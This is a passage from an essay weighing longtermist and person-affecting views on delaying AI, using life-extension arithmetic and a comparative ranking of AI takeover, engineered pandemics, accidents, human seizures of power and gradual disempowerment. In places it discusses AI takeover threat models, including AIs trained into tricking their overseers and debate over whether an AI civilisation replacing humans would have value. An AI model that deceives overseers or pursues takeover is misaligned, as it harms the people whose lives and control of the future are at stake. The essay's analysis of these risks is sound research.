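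The 1.5 orders of magnitude are also close to the most that life extension can contribute under Bostrom's 1,400-year assumption, because every year is weighted equally. With his main settings for discounting, diminishing returns and quality, the long life is worth 2.6 ordinary ones, which narrows the distance by only 0.4 orders of magnitude.

Discounting future welfare could close the rest of the gap, but only by giving up longtermism. If everyone's welfare counts for 3% less with each year that passes, ten billion people living on Earth forever are worth 333 billion life-years, and the people alive today, with life extension, are worth 261 billion. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting welfare. It does seem harder to defend than impatience about one's own life. A person can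 care more about their next decade than their tenth century, but that gives them no reason to think a stranger's pain matters less because it happens later.

### Willingness to wait

The two views are much closer on how long to delay AI. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) suspected that many effective altruists would let 90% of humanity die, for example of ageing, to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. He thought this valued the human species far above actual human lives. Greenblatt replied in the discussion that these moral disagreements make little difference to most decisions. He saw the speed of AI development as the main exception, so he suggested when people with different views should stop waiting.

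On his figures, longtermists should keep delaying until another year would cut the risk by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. A utilitarian with a person-affecting view should stop delaying when another year would cut it by about one percentage point. For this second figure, he assumed that extra wealth quickly loses value above the current American standard of living, and that extra years of life do the same after the first 500.

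So the person-affecting threshold is only 10 to 100 times higher than the longtermist one. In Barnett's example, 90% of the people now alive die, which would take roughly 75 years at ordinary death rates. Waiting that long to reduce the risk by one percentage point means a reduction of 0.013 points a year, which is within Greenblatt's longtermist range. A longtermist who used the lower end of that range would accept the trade that Barnett found objectionable.

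The gap is small compared with the gap in stakes because the size of the stakes cancels out. Suppose that a good outcome is worth V and the risk of takeover is p. Another year of waiting cuts the risk by s, but it also brings a chance h of losing the good outcome for some other reason. Waiting is worthwhile if

sV > h(1 − p)V

Since V is on both sides, the result depends on h and not on whether the good outcome is worth 10^11 lives or 10^23. For people alive today, h is mostly their chance of dying that year, about 0.78%. With a 20% takeover risk, they should stop delaying AI once another year would lower the risk by less than about 0.6 percentage points, which is reasonably close to Greenblatt's figure. For longtermists, the good outcome can survive any number of individual deaths, so h is the chance that something else ruins humanity's prospects in the meantime. Greenblatt mentions a nuclear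 war that leads to social collapse, after which the survivors might build AI far less safely.

His longtermist threshold therefore depends on a guess about the dangers of war and politics. He thinks the threshold might fall considerably if governments could remove those dangers too. Bostrom's 2003 estimate, that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, implies a threshold of less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point per year of delay. At that threshold, the two views would again be very far apart.

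Greenblatt expected his threshold of one point to usually lead to similar decisions to his threshold of 0.1 or 0.01. Whether it does depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, the extra time a longtermist would wait is as follows.

| Yearly fall in risk | Extra wait if longtermists stop at 0.1 points | Extra wait if they stop at 0.01 points |
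|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | 44 years |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 94% (Gan's fitted scenario) | 10 months | 20 months |

Longtermists and people who hold the person-affecting view could support nearly the same pause if progress is fast, but if it is slow, longtermists would want a pause so long that many people alive today would die before it ended.

Life extension creates this disagreement. If aligned AI offered no extra years and no better life, people alive today would lose nothing by waiting and would have no reason to accept any risk. The more it offers, the sooner they should want it. In Bostrom's first timing model, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting nearly 11 years if AI adds 20 years of life, but only eight months if it adds 1,360. Counting the lost benefits therefore brings a person-affecting view closer to longtermism on how bad a takeover would be,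 but further from it on how bad a delay would be.

Most people may be closer to the longtermist threshold than to the person-affecting utilitarian one. Greenblatt thought, with low confidence, that they care little about life extension and a lot about avoiding the collapse of society. He guessed that their threshold might be about three times the longtermist one. He also thought they might refuse to build AI at all if nobody could get the risk below 20%. If he is right, the person-affecting utilitarian's view is unusual, and a government that followed its citizens' wishes would wait longer than is optimal in Bostrom's models.

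### If value never levels off

The gap in stakes could close if living people were able to benefit from astronomical resources themselves, as Bostrom suggested in 2003. He noted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, but thought advanced technology might offer new ways to turn resources into well-being.

If eight billion people each lived a billion subjective years, they would live the equivalent of 10^17 lives. Even a 1% chance of this amounts to 10^15 lives in expectation, ten times the restricted estimate of all future lives on Earth. The comparison is a little unfair, since the restricted estimate excludes the technologies that would make such long lives possible. If those technologies arrive, the future population would be much larger too.

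A fairer test is to give people alive today all the resources that a longtermist would use for new people. If eight billion people shared a supercluster that could support 10^23 people, each would have enough to support 12.5 trillion. How much this narrows the gap with longtermism depends on how quickly additional resources lose value to one person.

| How value grows with resources | Value of one person's share, in ordinary lives | Remaining gap |
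|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 12.5 trillion | none |
| At the rate Bostrom uses for extra years (γ = 0.26) | about 5 billion | 2,500 times |
| Each doubling adds one ordinary life | about 45 | 280 billion times |
| Up to a ceiling, as in Jones's model with γ = 2 | less than 1.2 | over 10 trillion times |

Nobody has evidence that would show which of these rows is right. Bostrom's γ of 0.26 is already uncertain for a life of 1,400 years, and the table applies it to lives trillions of times longer. His alternative function levels off at about seven ordinary lives. My guess is that a ceiling, or something close to one, is more likely for a recognisably human life, but this is less clear for a mind that could keep growing.

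Someone who keeps growing may also stop being the person who had the original stake. If the woman's connection to her future self halves every 200 years, an endless life is worth only about 290 years to her now. If some fraction of the connection lasted forever, even 10%, a billion-year life would be worth 100 million years. So the value of a longer life to existing people can become astronomical only if their concern for their future selves never fades completely.

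### Whether copies would count

Greenblatt argued that someone with a person-affecting view who counts benefits in proportion to their size should probably care most about using future resources to simulate huge numbers of happy copies of existing people. Hardly anyone with a person-affecting view wants this. He took that as a sign that they really care about satisfying the preferences of people now alive, with each further benefit mattering less.

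The copies may not benefit anyone who exists today. Suppose a computer scans a woman's brain and runs a thousand copies of her mind while she goes on living. One copy takes up the violin and another is in terrible pain. They can't both be the same person as her, because then they would be the same person as each other. If they are new people who remember her life, a person-affecting view gives us no more reason to create them than to create a thousand happy children.

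A familiar reply is that identity may not be what matters. If the scan had destroyed her brain and produced a single copy, many people would think she had survived, or had something just as good. Making a second copy doesn't weaken her relation to the first. So each copy seems to have whatever made the single copy worth caring about, and it would be strange to count making two copies as a failure if making one would have been a success.

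I find this a convincing argument that being copied needn't be as bad as death, but it doesn't follow that a thousand copies are a thousand times as good as one. Suppose the woman learns the day after the scan that she can either have another 40 years herself, or die tonight so that two of her copies get 40 extra years each. Most people in her place would choose the 40 years for themselves. She won't experience anything that happens to the copies, and their happiness seems more like a sister's than her own. Before the scan she might feel differently, since she could expect to wake up as any of them. But even then, she would need only one way to survive, and a thousand copies would mostly give her more of them.

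In the same exchange, Barnett said he might identify more with an AI trained to behave like him than with the human species. Greenblatt thought that what such an AI would do with its resources mattered more. A person can want a like-minded successor to have power without experiencing the successor's pleasures, just as a parent can want a child to inherit the farm.

If copies count only as new people, Greenblatt is mostly right that diminishing returns are the crux, but they separate the person-affecting view from total utilitarianism only when combined with a refusal to count extra people. A total utilitarian can agree that a trillion people's resources would be nearly wasted on one person, and use them to create a trillion new people instead. On a person-affecting view, creating those people adds no value.

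Diminishing returns also make it easy to satisfy both sides once a takeover has been avoided. Greenblatt thinks a trillionth of the universe's resources would easily be enough to let everyone live as long as they wanted and preserve some basic continuity of human civilisation. By Bostrom's figures, that share could support 10^11 people, more than 12 times the number alive now.

### What a civilisation of AIs would be worth

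The distance to longtermism would also shrink if AIs built a valuable civilisation after a takeover, because the takeover would then destroy less of the long-run future's value than longtermists suppose. Barnett (2026) thinks this is possible, so he calls a takeover a "catastrophe of replacement" in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*.

Greenblatt accepts that such a civilisation could have great value, but estimates that AIs that took over would achieve only 10% to 30% of what humans would have done with the universe. He would expect aliens to achieve 50% to 90%. Barnett found this bizarre, since developers train AIs on human writing and try to align them, while aliens would have no connection to us. Greenblatt answered that a takeover is itself evidence that alignment failed, and that training would have rewarded the AIs in control for tricking their overseers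 and ruthlessly pursuing high scores. Barnett pointed out that humans also deceive each other and pursue status, and didn't think a takeover was strong evidence about the AIs' values.

Both were guessing. Greenblatt had spent about one day on the question, and he thought that people whose judgement he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it. He also quoted Paul Christiano's warning that AIs might resemble corporations more than children. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximising profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value.

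Even a generous estimate of the AIs' value barely narrows the gap in stakes. If they achieved 30% of the possible value, a longtermist would still count a loss equal to 70% of 10^23 lives. For that loss to be as small as the one suffered by people alive today, the value of the AI civilisation could fall short of the human one's by only about a trillionth.

Barnett doesn't need the two to match exactly, because he denies that anyone can predict which would be better. He also thinks control may eventually pass to AIs whatever people do, so advocates of delay have to show that delay would permanently improve the future. Greaves and MacAskill give a reason to think a takeover could have permanent effects. A superintelligent AI could copy itself, would never age and could monitor every part of society, so its goals might last as long as civilisation. Barnett doubts that values will become fixed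 soon after powerful AI arrives. But even if the chance of that were only one in a thousand, the expected loss would far exceed anything at stake for people alive today, unless one also rejects arguments that depend on small chances of enormous losses.

Greaves and MacAskill note that after a takeover there might be as many minds as there would have been otherwise, though most of them would be AIs. On a wide person-affecting view, different possible people count as counterparts, so it matters how well those lives go. If AIs can have welfare, a wide view would imply much the same verdict on the takeover as total utilitarianism, and nearly the whole gap with longtermism would close without any appeal to life extension. On a narrow view, the future minds are different people in each case, so the gap remains.

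Barnett's own values fall between the two camps. In the 2023 discussion he gave rough scores to four outcomes, which he said he hadn't thought about much:

- aligned AI tomorrow, 100%
- aligned AI in 100 years, 50%
- unaligned AI tomorrow, 15%
- unaligned AI in 100 years, 25%

Another commenter asked why a century's delay should halve the value of aligned AI. Barnett replied that he cares less about humanity as a species than about people who exist now, their relationships and communities, and their present values, much of which will be gone in 100 years. That would also explain why he thinks unaligned AI is less bad if it arrives later.

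On Barnett's scores, a century's delay that removed all the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk today were above 59%. If the value of aligned AI falls steadily over the century and the risk is already small, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points. That is almost the same threshold as for someone who cares only about people alive today. So although Barnett gives AI successors some value, his scores lead to roughly the same choices about delay as a person-affecting view.

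### Willingness to pay

A donor who counts only existing people may still fund different work than a longtermist would. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted work would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If each catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the money would save 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so a donor who counts only existing people should buy nets. For a longtermist who uses the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, the same AI safety project saves lives at $1 each, so the longtermist should fund it.

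Life extension does little to change the first donor's mind, because a child saved from malaria might also live to see a cure for ageing, so the prospect of a very long life makes both options more valuable. The size of the risk matters more. If $1 billion still prevented 1% of catastrophes, AI safety would be the cheaper way to save existing lives once the risk was above about 0.3%. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the risk at 1% to 10%, which would mean a cost of $125 to $1,250 per life. At those prices both donors should choose AI safety.

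Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case for governments using standard cost-benefit analysis. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They assume this would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, which is low by US government standards, and with ten years of discounting at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion. Around 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, alone exceeds the cost.

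Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. Counting long lives would add relatively little to the cautious version, raising the $646 billion to roughly $870 billion, because at a 7% discount rate a 1,400-year life is worth only about a third more than an ordinary one.

The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend it as modest by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. It looks more modest still if advanced AI is close. They take their AI risk from the philosopher Toby Ord, who combined a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Spread evenly over a century, the resulting 10% risk is about 1% per decade. If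 the AI arrives this decade, the risk is nearer 20%, and the programme would need to prevent only one such catastrophe in 200.

They also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on longtermism. Many of the projects that longtermists most want, including AI safety research, already pass the cost-benefit test. Further projects would achieve less because the first ones would already have removed some of the risk. In their example, safer laboratories and early detection of new pathogens would each cut a 1% risk to 0.5% if funded alone. Whichever a government funded second would remove only another 0.25 percentage points.

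This is plausible for spending at today's low levels, but "almost as much" is a judgement, and the numbers in the example are invented. A longtermist might still care a great deal about the last 0.25 points. Only longtermists have much reason to fund some measures, such as refuges where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. They think $5 a year from each American, or $1.65 billion a year in total, would be enough for extensive refuges.

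The agreement doesn't extend to slowing AI down. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government committed to longtermism might regulate new technology so cautiously that its citizens missed out on cures and longer lives, and they expect voters to reject such a government. A person-affecting utilitarian would often have reason to reject it too, even after supporting the whole safety budget.

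## How the argument changes the ranking of AI risks

Anyone who wants to protect people alive today has to decide which dangers from AI to work on first. Besides a takeover, someone could use AI to engineer a pandemic, an AI system could cause a large accident, a small group could use AI to seize power, or humans could gradually lose influence. Counting the lost benefits makes a takeover much worse than counting only the deaths, but it does much less to raise takeover above the other risks, because someone who dies in a pandemic also misses out on whatever aligned AI would have given them.

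### Takeovers and pandemics

The calculations here assume, as before, that eight billion people each have 40 ordinary years left, or 1,400 with aligned AI, and that every year counts equally.

Suppose an engineered pandemic kills 10% of people, of all ages, and aligned AI reaches the survivors on schedule. The 800 million dead lose 32 billion years of ordinary life. If a takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, the dead lose 160 billion years of ordinary life, five times as many. When the lost benefits of aligned AI are included, the pandemic's victims lose 1,400 years each, or 1,120 billion years in total. The takeover's total is 11,040 billion years if its survivors live ordinary lives, about ten times as many. Including the lost benefits multiplies the takeover's total by 69 and the pandemic's by 35, so the ratio between them only roughly doubles.

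More generally, suppose a takeover kills a share d of humanity, and each survivor loses a share b of the value of a long life. Compared with a danger that kills people but lets the survivors benefit from aligned AI, the lost benefits raise the takeover's importance by a factor of

1 + b(1 − d)/d

Survivors who get 40 years instead of 1,400 lose 97% of the life they could have had, so b is close to 1 and the boost is roughly one divided by the share of people killed. The boost is smaller if aligned AI would add only 20 years, or if people discount the future.

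| Share of people the takeover kills | Boost, 1,400-year life | Boost, 1,400 years discounted at 3% | Boost, 60-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 89% (Levin) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 9.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 97 | 45 | 34 |

The argument does not raise the priority of a takeover that kills everyone, because nobody survives to miss the benefits. It therefore adds least for people like Yudkowsky, who expect a takeover to kill nearly everyone. They already have a strong case, based on people alive today, for ranking takeover first, and the lost benefits don't widen its lead over other lethal dangers. The argument also adds nothing if the AIs extend the survivors' lives, since then only the dead lose anything. It raises the priority of takeover substantially only if most people survive but don't get life-extending medicine.

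Counting the lost benefits can even narrow the gap between the takeover and the pandemic. Suppose the pandemic mostly kills old people, who would have lived another ten years on average. If we count only ordinary years of life, the takeover is 20 times as bad as the pandemic. But if aligned AI would have arrived in time to rejuvenate the pandemic's victims, they lose as many centuries as anyone else, and the takeover is only ten times as bad.

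### Setbacks and recovery

A pandemic on that scale would probably also delay aligned AI. If it killed many of the engineers and closed chip factories, development might take ten years longer. At a yearly death rate of about 0.8%, some 540 million survivors would die of ordinary causes during those years. Their deaths would add a loss of about 750 billion life-years, two thirds of the loss from the pandemic deaths themselves.

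The total loss would then be about 1,870 billion life-years, and the takeover would be only about six times as bad as the pandemic. A delay of 12 to 15 years would bring the ratio back to five to one, the same as when only deaths are counted. If the survivors never got aligned AI in their lifetimes, they would lose 10,910 billion life-years, almost as much as would be lost in the takeover. So for people alive today, whether civilisation recovers within a few decades matters more than whether the pandemic kills 10% or 20% of them.

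Ten extra years might also make AI safer. A ten-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it reduces a 20% takeover risk to about 13%, which steady research could achieve. But a world that had just lost 800 million people might have little money for safety research, and governments might be more willing to risk using a dangerous system. The extra time would be much less useful than ten years of planned caution.

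Bostrom expects the period just before superintelligence to be dangerous because specialised AI systems could control huge swarms of drones, disrupt politics, raise the stakes of a conflict between great powers or help more people make bioweapons. He thinks the death rate is more likely to rise sharply than to fall sharply around that time, since medical breakthroughs would take longer to affect it. Work on pandemics is therefore useful to someone who mainly wants to live to see aligned AI.

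Most accidents would do far less direct damage than a takeover. Suppose an AI system that controls power grids and chemical plants fails and kills a million people. Counting the benefits of aligned AI they would miss, they would lose 1.4 billion life-years, about an eight-thousandth of what people would lose in the takeover. But if governments responded by delaying aligned AI for a year, the people who died in the meantime would lose about 87 billion life-years, more than 60 times as much. The response could therefore matter far more to living people than the accident itself. A pause could save many more people than the accident killed if it fixed a serious flaw, but it would cause a larger loss than the accident if it left the takeover risk unchanged.

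### Rulers with an aligned AI

A small group that controlled an aligned AI system might seize power without killing anyone. A list of catastrophes based only on deaths would omit this outcome. If lost benefits also count, the size of the loss depends mostly on whether the rulers share life extension.

If the rulers keep the medicine from everyone else, people lose about 10,880 billion life-years, or 99% of what they would lose in a takeover that killed half of them. They lose none if the rulers share it with everyone. Even a one in ten chance that the rulers would withhold it makes the seizure about as bad, on average, as the pandemic that kills 10%. Someone who discounts future years at 3% annually puts more weight on killing, because earlier years count for more. For them, rulers who withhold the medicine but kill nobody do about 60% as much harm as the takeover that kills half.

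Rulers who share it could still do great damage. If life under them were a tenth worse than life with aligned AI in a free society, people would lose the equivalent of 1,120 billion years of good life, which again matches the loss from the pandemic. People who also value political freedom for its own sake would count the loss as larger.

People disagree about how rulers would behave. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. He notes that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AIs to be helpful and honest and can monitor them much more closely. People who seized power would also be unusually ruthless, and some might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI.

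A takeover would also be evidence that the AI's training had failed. Davidson replies that training might have failed to make the AI accept human control but still given it fairly good values. He is less confident about future systems, because developers may train them mostly on automated tasks that reward success and rarely kindness.

He also gives a reason for hope about human rulers. Many people treat others badly because they gain from it, and a ruler with total security and enormous wealth would have less to gain. If extending the lives of another billion people cost the rulers almost nothing, even selfish ones might do it to be popular.

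Commenters discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong raised a difference between the two kinds of takeover that matters more to people alive today. An AI that took over could have goals that led to human extinction, but almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. One commenter argued that most human desires beyond physical needs are about other people, so a ruler who wants to be loved or feared needs other people to exist.

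Another commenter doubted that this would protect many people. Past conquerors treated some of their subjects well because they needed their subjects' cooperation, and nobody has yet held power without needing it. The commenter thought Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced people with AIs he preferred. AI companions might also be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones, so even a sociable dictator might not want billions of people around. The first commenter answered that people would still prefer human company, and that a terrible regime with survivors can at least change.

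Human rulers seem less likely than misaligned AIs to kill nearly everyone. But the social motives that would lead them to keep people alive could also lead them to withhold life extension. Once everything is cheap, a ruler who wants to feel superior gains nothing from others' poverty, but he might enjoy being one of the few who never age. He could also use the treatments to reward loyalty. Dictatorships do sometimes spread medicine widely. The Soviet Union, for example, proposed the worldwide campaign that eradicated smallpox. But Soviet leaders needed healthy workers and soldiers, which rulers with advanced AI would not need.

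A change of regime could recover much of the loss if it came soon enough. If rulers withheld the treatments for 20 years before losing power, about 15% of today's population would die during that time, a loss comparable to a pandemic that killed the same share. But these rulers might keep power longer than past dictators, who often lost it by dying, because they would no longer age.

### A gradual loss of influence

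Humans might also lose control without any group or machine setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, voting, consumer choice and the less visible pressure that comes from being needed could all weaken. Aligning each AI system with its owner might not prevent this. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that civilisation could still drift towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

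Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people's share of influence shrinks but they may remain rich. In the absolute case, they can no longer secure their basic needs, and the process could end in human extinction. How much life extension and abundance people would miss depends almost entirely on which case occurs, and the same is true for survivors of a takeover.

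Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, similarly distinguishes three ways a takeover could disempower people: domination, in which AIs have illegitimate control over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build a good life; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity stops influencing the course of civilisation. Only incapacitation necessarily deprives people of years of good life. Bales thinks AIs could control people by employing them, or protect themselves by restricting a few dangerous technologies, without ruining anybody's daily life. Incapacitation becomes more likely if the AIs' goals have no limits on scale or time, since they might then seek every resource and treat even slight interference as a threat.

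Even restrictions on a few technologies could cost people their long lives, though, if they covered biotechnology.

Life extension would also leave people more dependent on whoever ran the medical system if it required repeated treatment. People could keep the effects of a single permanent treatment even after losing their influence, but if they needed repairs every ten years, they would need enough wealth or political power to obtain them for centuries. A government that no longer relied on its citizens' taxes might keep paying for them out of habit or goodwill, but citizens would have little to bargain with if it stopped.

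A slow decline is better for people alive today than a sudden takeover, because aligned systems could deliver many of the benefits before humans lost their influence. Suppose everyone receives rejuvenation treatments now, but humanity goes extinct 50 years later. Without discounting, each person loses more than 96% of the value of the long life. At a 3% discount rate, they lose only about 22%, because the first 50 years are worth much more than the later centuries. An immediate takeover would take those first 50 years as well, so people who discount the future have a much stronger reason to worry about takeover than about a slow decline.

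### How likely each danger is

A ranking also depends on probabilities, and some recent estimates for takeover are high. Christiano, who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026, said in November that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself, not for the board. In a lecture that month, he described a takeover within three years as "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

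Christiano also told his audience that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them, a remark that Gibbs (2026) quotes in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. If the chance of a takeover is 50% and it would kill half of humanity, each person has a 25% chance of dying in it and another 25% chance of surviving but losing the benefits of aligned AI. Christiano thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill many people, but says it would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

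These are one expert's judgements, and Barnett, for instance, thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low. But they are estimates of the relevant event, whereas estimates for pandemics mostly concern much smaller disasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The best generalist forecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

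*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than the 800 million in the pandemic above. Counting the lost benefits, 12,000 deaths would mean losing 17 million life-years. A takeover risk of one in 650,000 a year would cause about the same expected loss. So rare pandemics that kill a large share of humanity matter much more for this comparison than the typical attack. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and people with strong forecasting records considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. AI models have improved so much since then that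 this ranking deserves only a little weight.

The next table multiplies each loss by an illustrative probability over the coming decades and gives the result in billions of life-years. The probability for takeover is 10%, though Christiano would put it higher and Barnett lower. There are no good estimates for the other rows, so their probabilities only show how the ranking works.

| Danger | Probability | Expected loss, deaths only | Expected loss with lost benefits |
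|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that kills half, with ordinary lives for the rest | 10% | 16 | 1,104 |
| Human group seizes power without killing; half the time it withholds life extension | 5% | 0 | 272 |
| Gradual loss of influence; one time in ten people lose access to life extension | 10% | 0 | 109 |
| Pandemic that kills 10% and delays AI by ten years | 1% | 0.3 | 19 |
| Accident that kills a million people, with no delay | 50% | 0.02 | 0.7 |

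Takeover ranks first whether we count only deaths or also the lost benefits. Human rulers and gradual disempowerment rank last when only deaths count, but move ahead of the pandemic when lost benefits are included. Including them makes the expected loss from takeover 69 times as large, but lowers takeover's share of the total from 98% to 73%. Counting lost benefits therefore gives people more reason to worry about takeover, but weakens the case for concentrating on it alone. At a 3% discount rate, the order is the same and takeover's share is about 80%.

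Takeover's first place depends on how likely it is assumed to be. If the risk were 1%, takeover would still rank first by deaths, but with lost benefits included it would fall well behind a human seizure of power and roughly level with gradual disempowerment. If rulers would withhold life extension one time in 50 instead of half the time, the loss from a human seizure of power would be about 11 billion life-years, which would rank it below the pandemic. Better evidence about how rulers would behave could change the ranking more than better evidence about pandemics.

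The table shows how much people could lose, not how much good a donor could do. Well-understood work against pandemics might still be a better use of money than an unpromising project on takeover. Some precautions would reduce several dangers. For example, Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, partly because a rival could steal the algorithms and race ahead while a more careful company slowed down. Christiano estimates, according to Constantin, that fixing the security would take at least months and perhaps a year. The same protection would make it harder for a small group to steal the means of seizing power.

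### The longtermist ranking

A longtermist would also rank takeover near the top and an ordinary accident near the bottom. The two rankings differ mainly on dangers that leave living people comfortable but permanently change who controls the future.

Suppose that any permanent loss of control, whether to AIs or to a few people, destroys 80% of the value of the long-run future. This figure is within the range of Greenblatt's guesses for AI takeovers, but applying it to human rulers is a simplification. With the probabilities in the table, takeover and gradual disempowerment would each reduce the future's expected value by 8%, and a human seizure of power would reduce it by 4%. Gradual disempowerment is a tenth as important as takeover on the person-affecting view but equally important to a longtermist, who cares who directs civilisation even in the nine out of ten cases where living people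 keep their medicine.

A coup by human rulers is harder to rank. If the rulers shared life extension but kept control forever, people alive today might do very well while the long-run future lost most of its value. If they withheld the treatments for 80 years and then gave way to a good government, nearly everyone alive today would lose almost everything they stood to gain, but the delay would matter very little to a longtermist. To protect against such a coup, someone with a person-affecting view would therefore most want guaranteed access to medicine, while a longtermist would most want a way to remove the rulers.

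Longtermists and people who hold the person-affecting view also disagree about pandemics. For a longtermist, a pandemic that kills 10% of people and delays AI by ten years matters mainly if it makes civilisation less likely to recover or leads survivors to build AI less safely. The 540 million people who die during the delay are a tiny part of what a longtermist counts, but they are about 40% of the people whom the pandemic and the delay prevent from reaching aligned AI. If the delay gave researchers time to make AI much safer, a longtermist might even see it as a gain that could outweigh those deaths.
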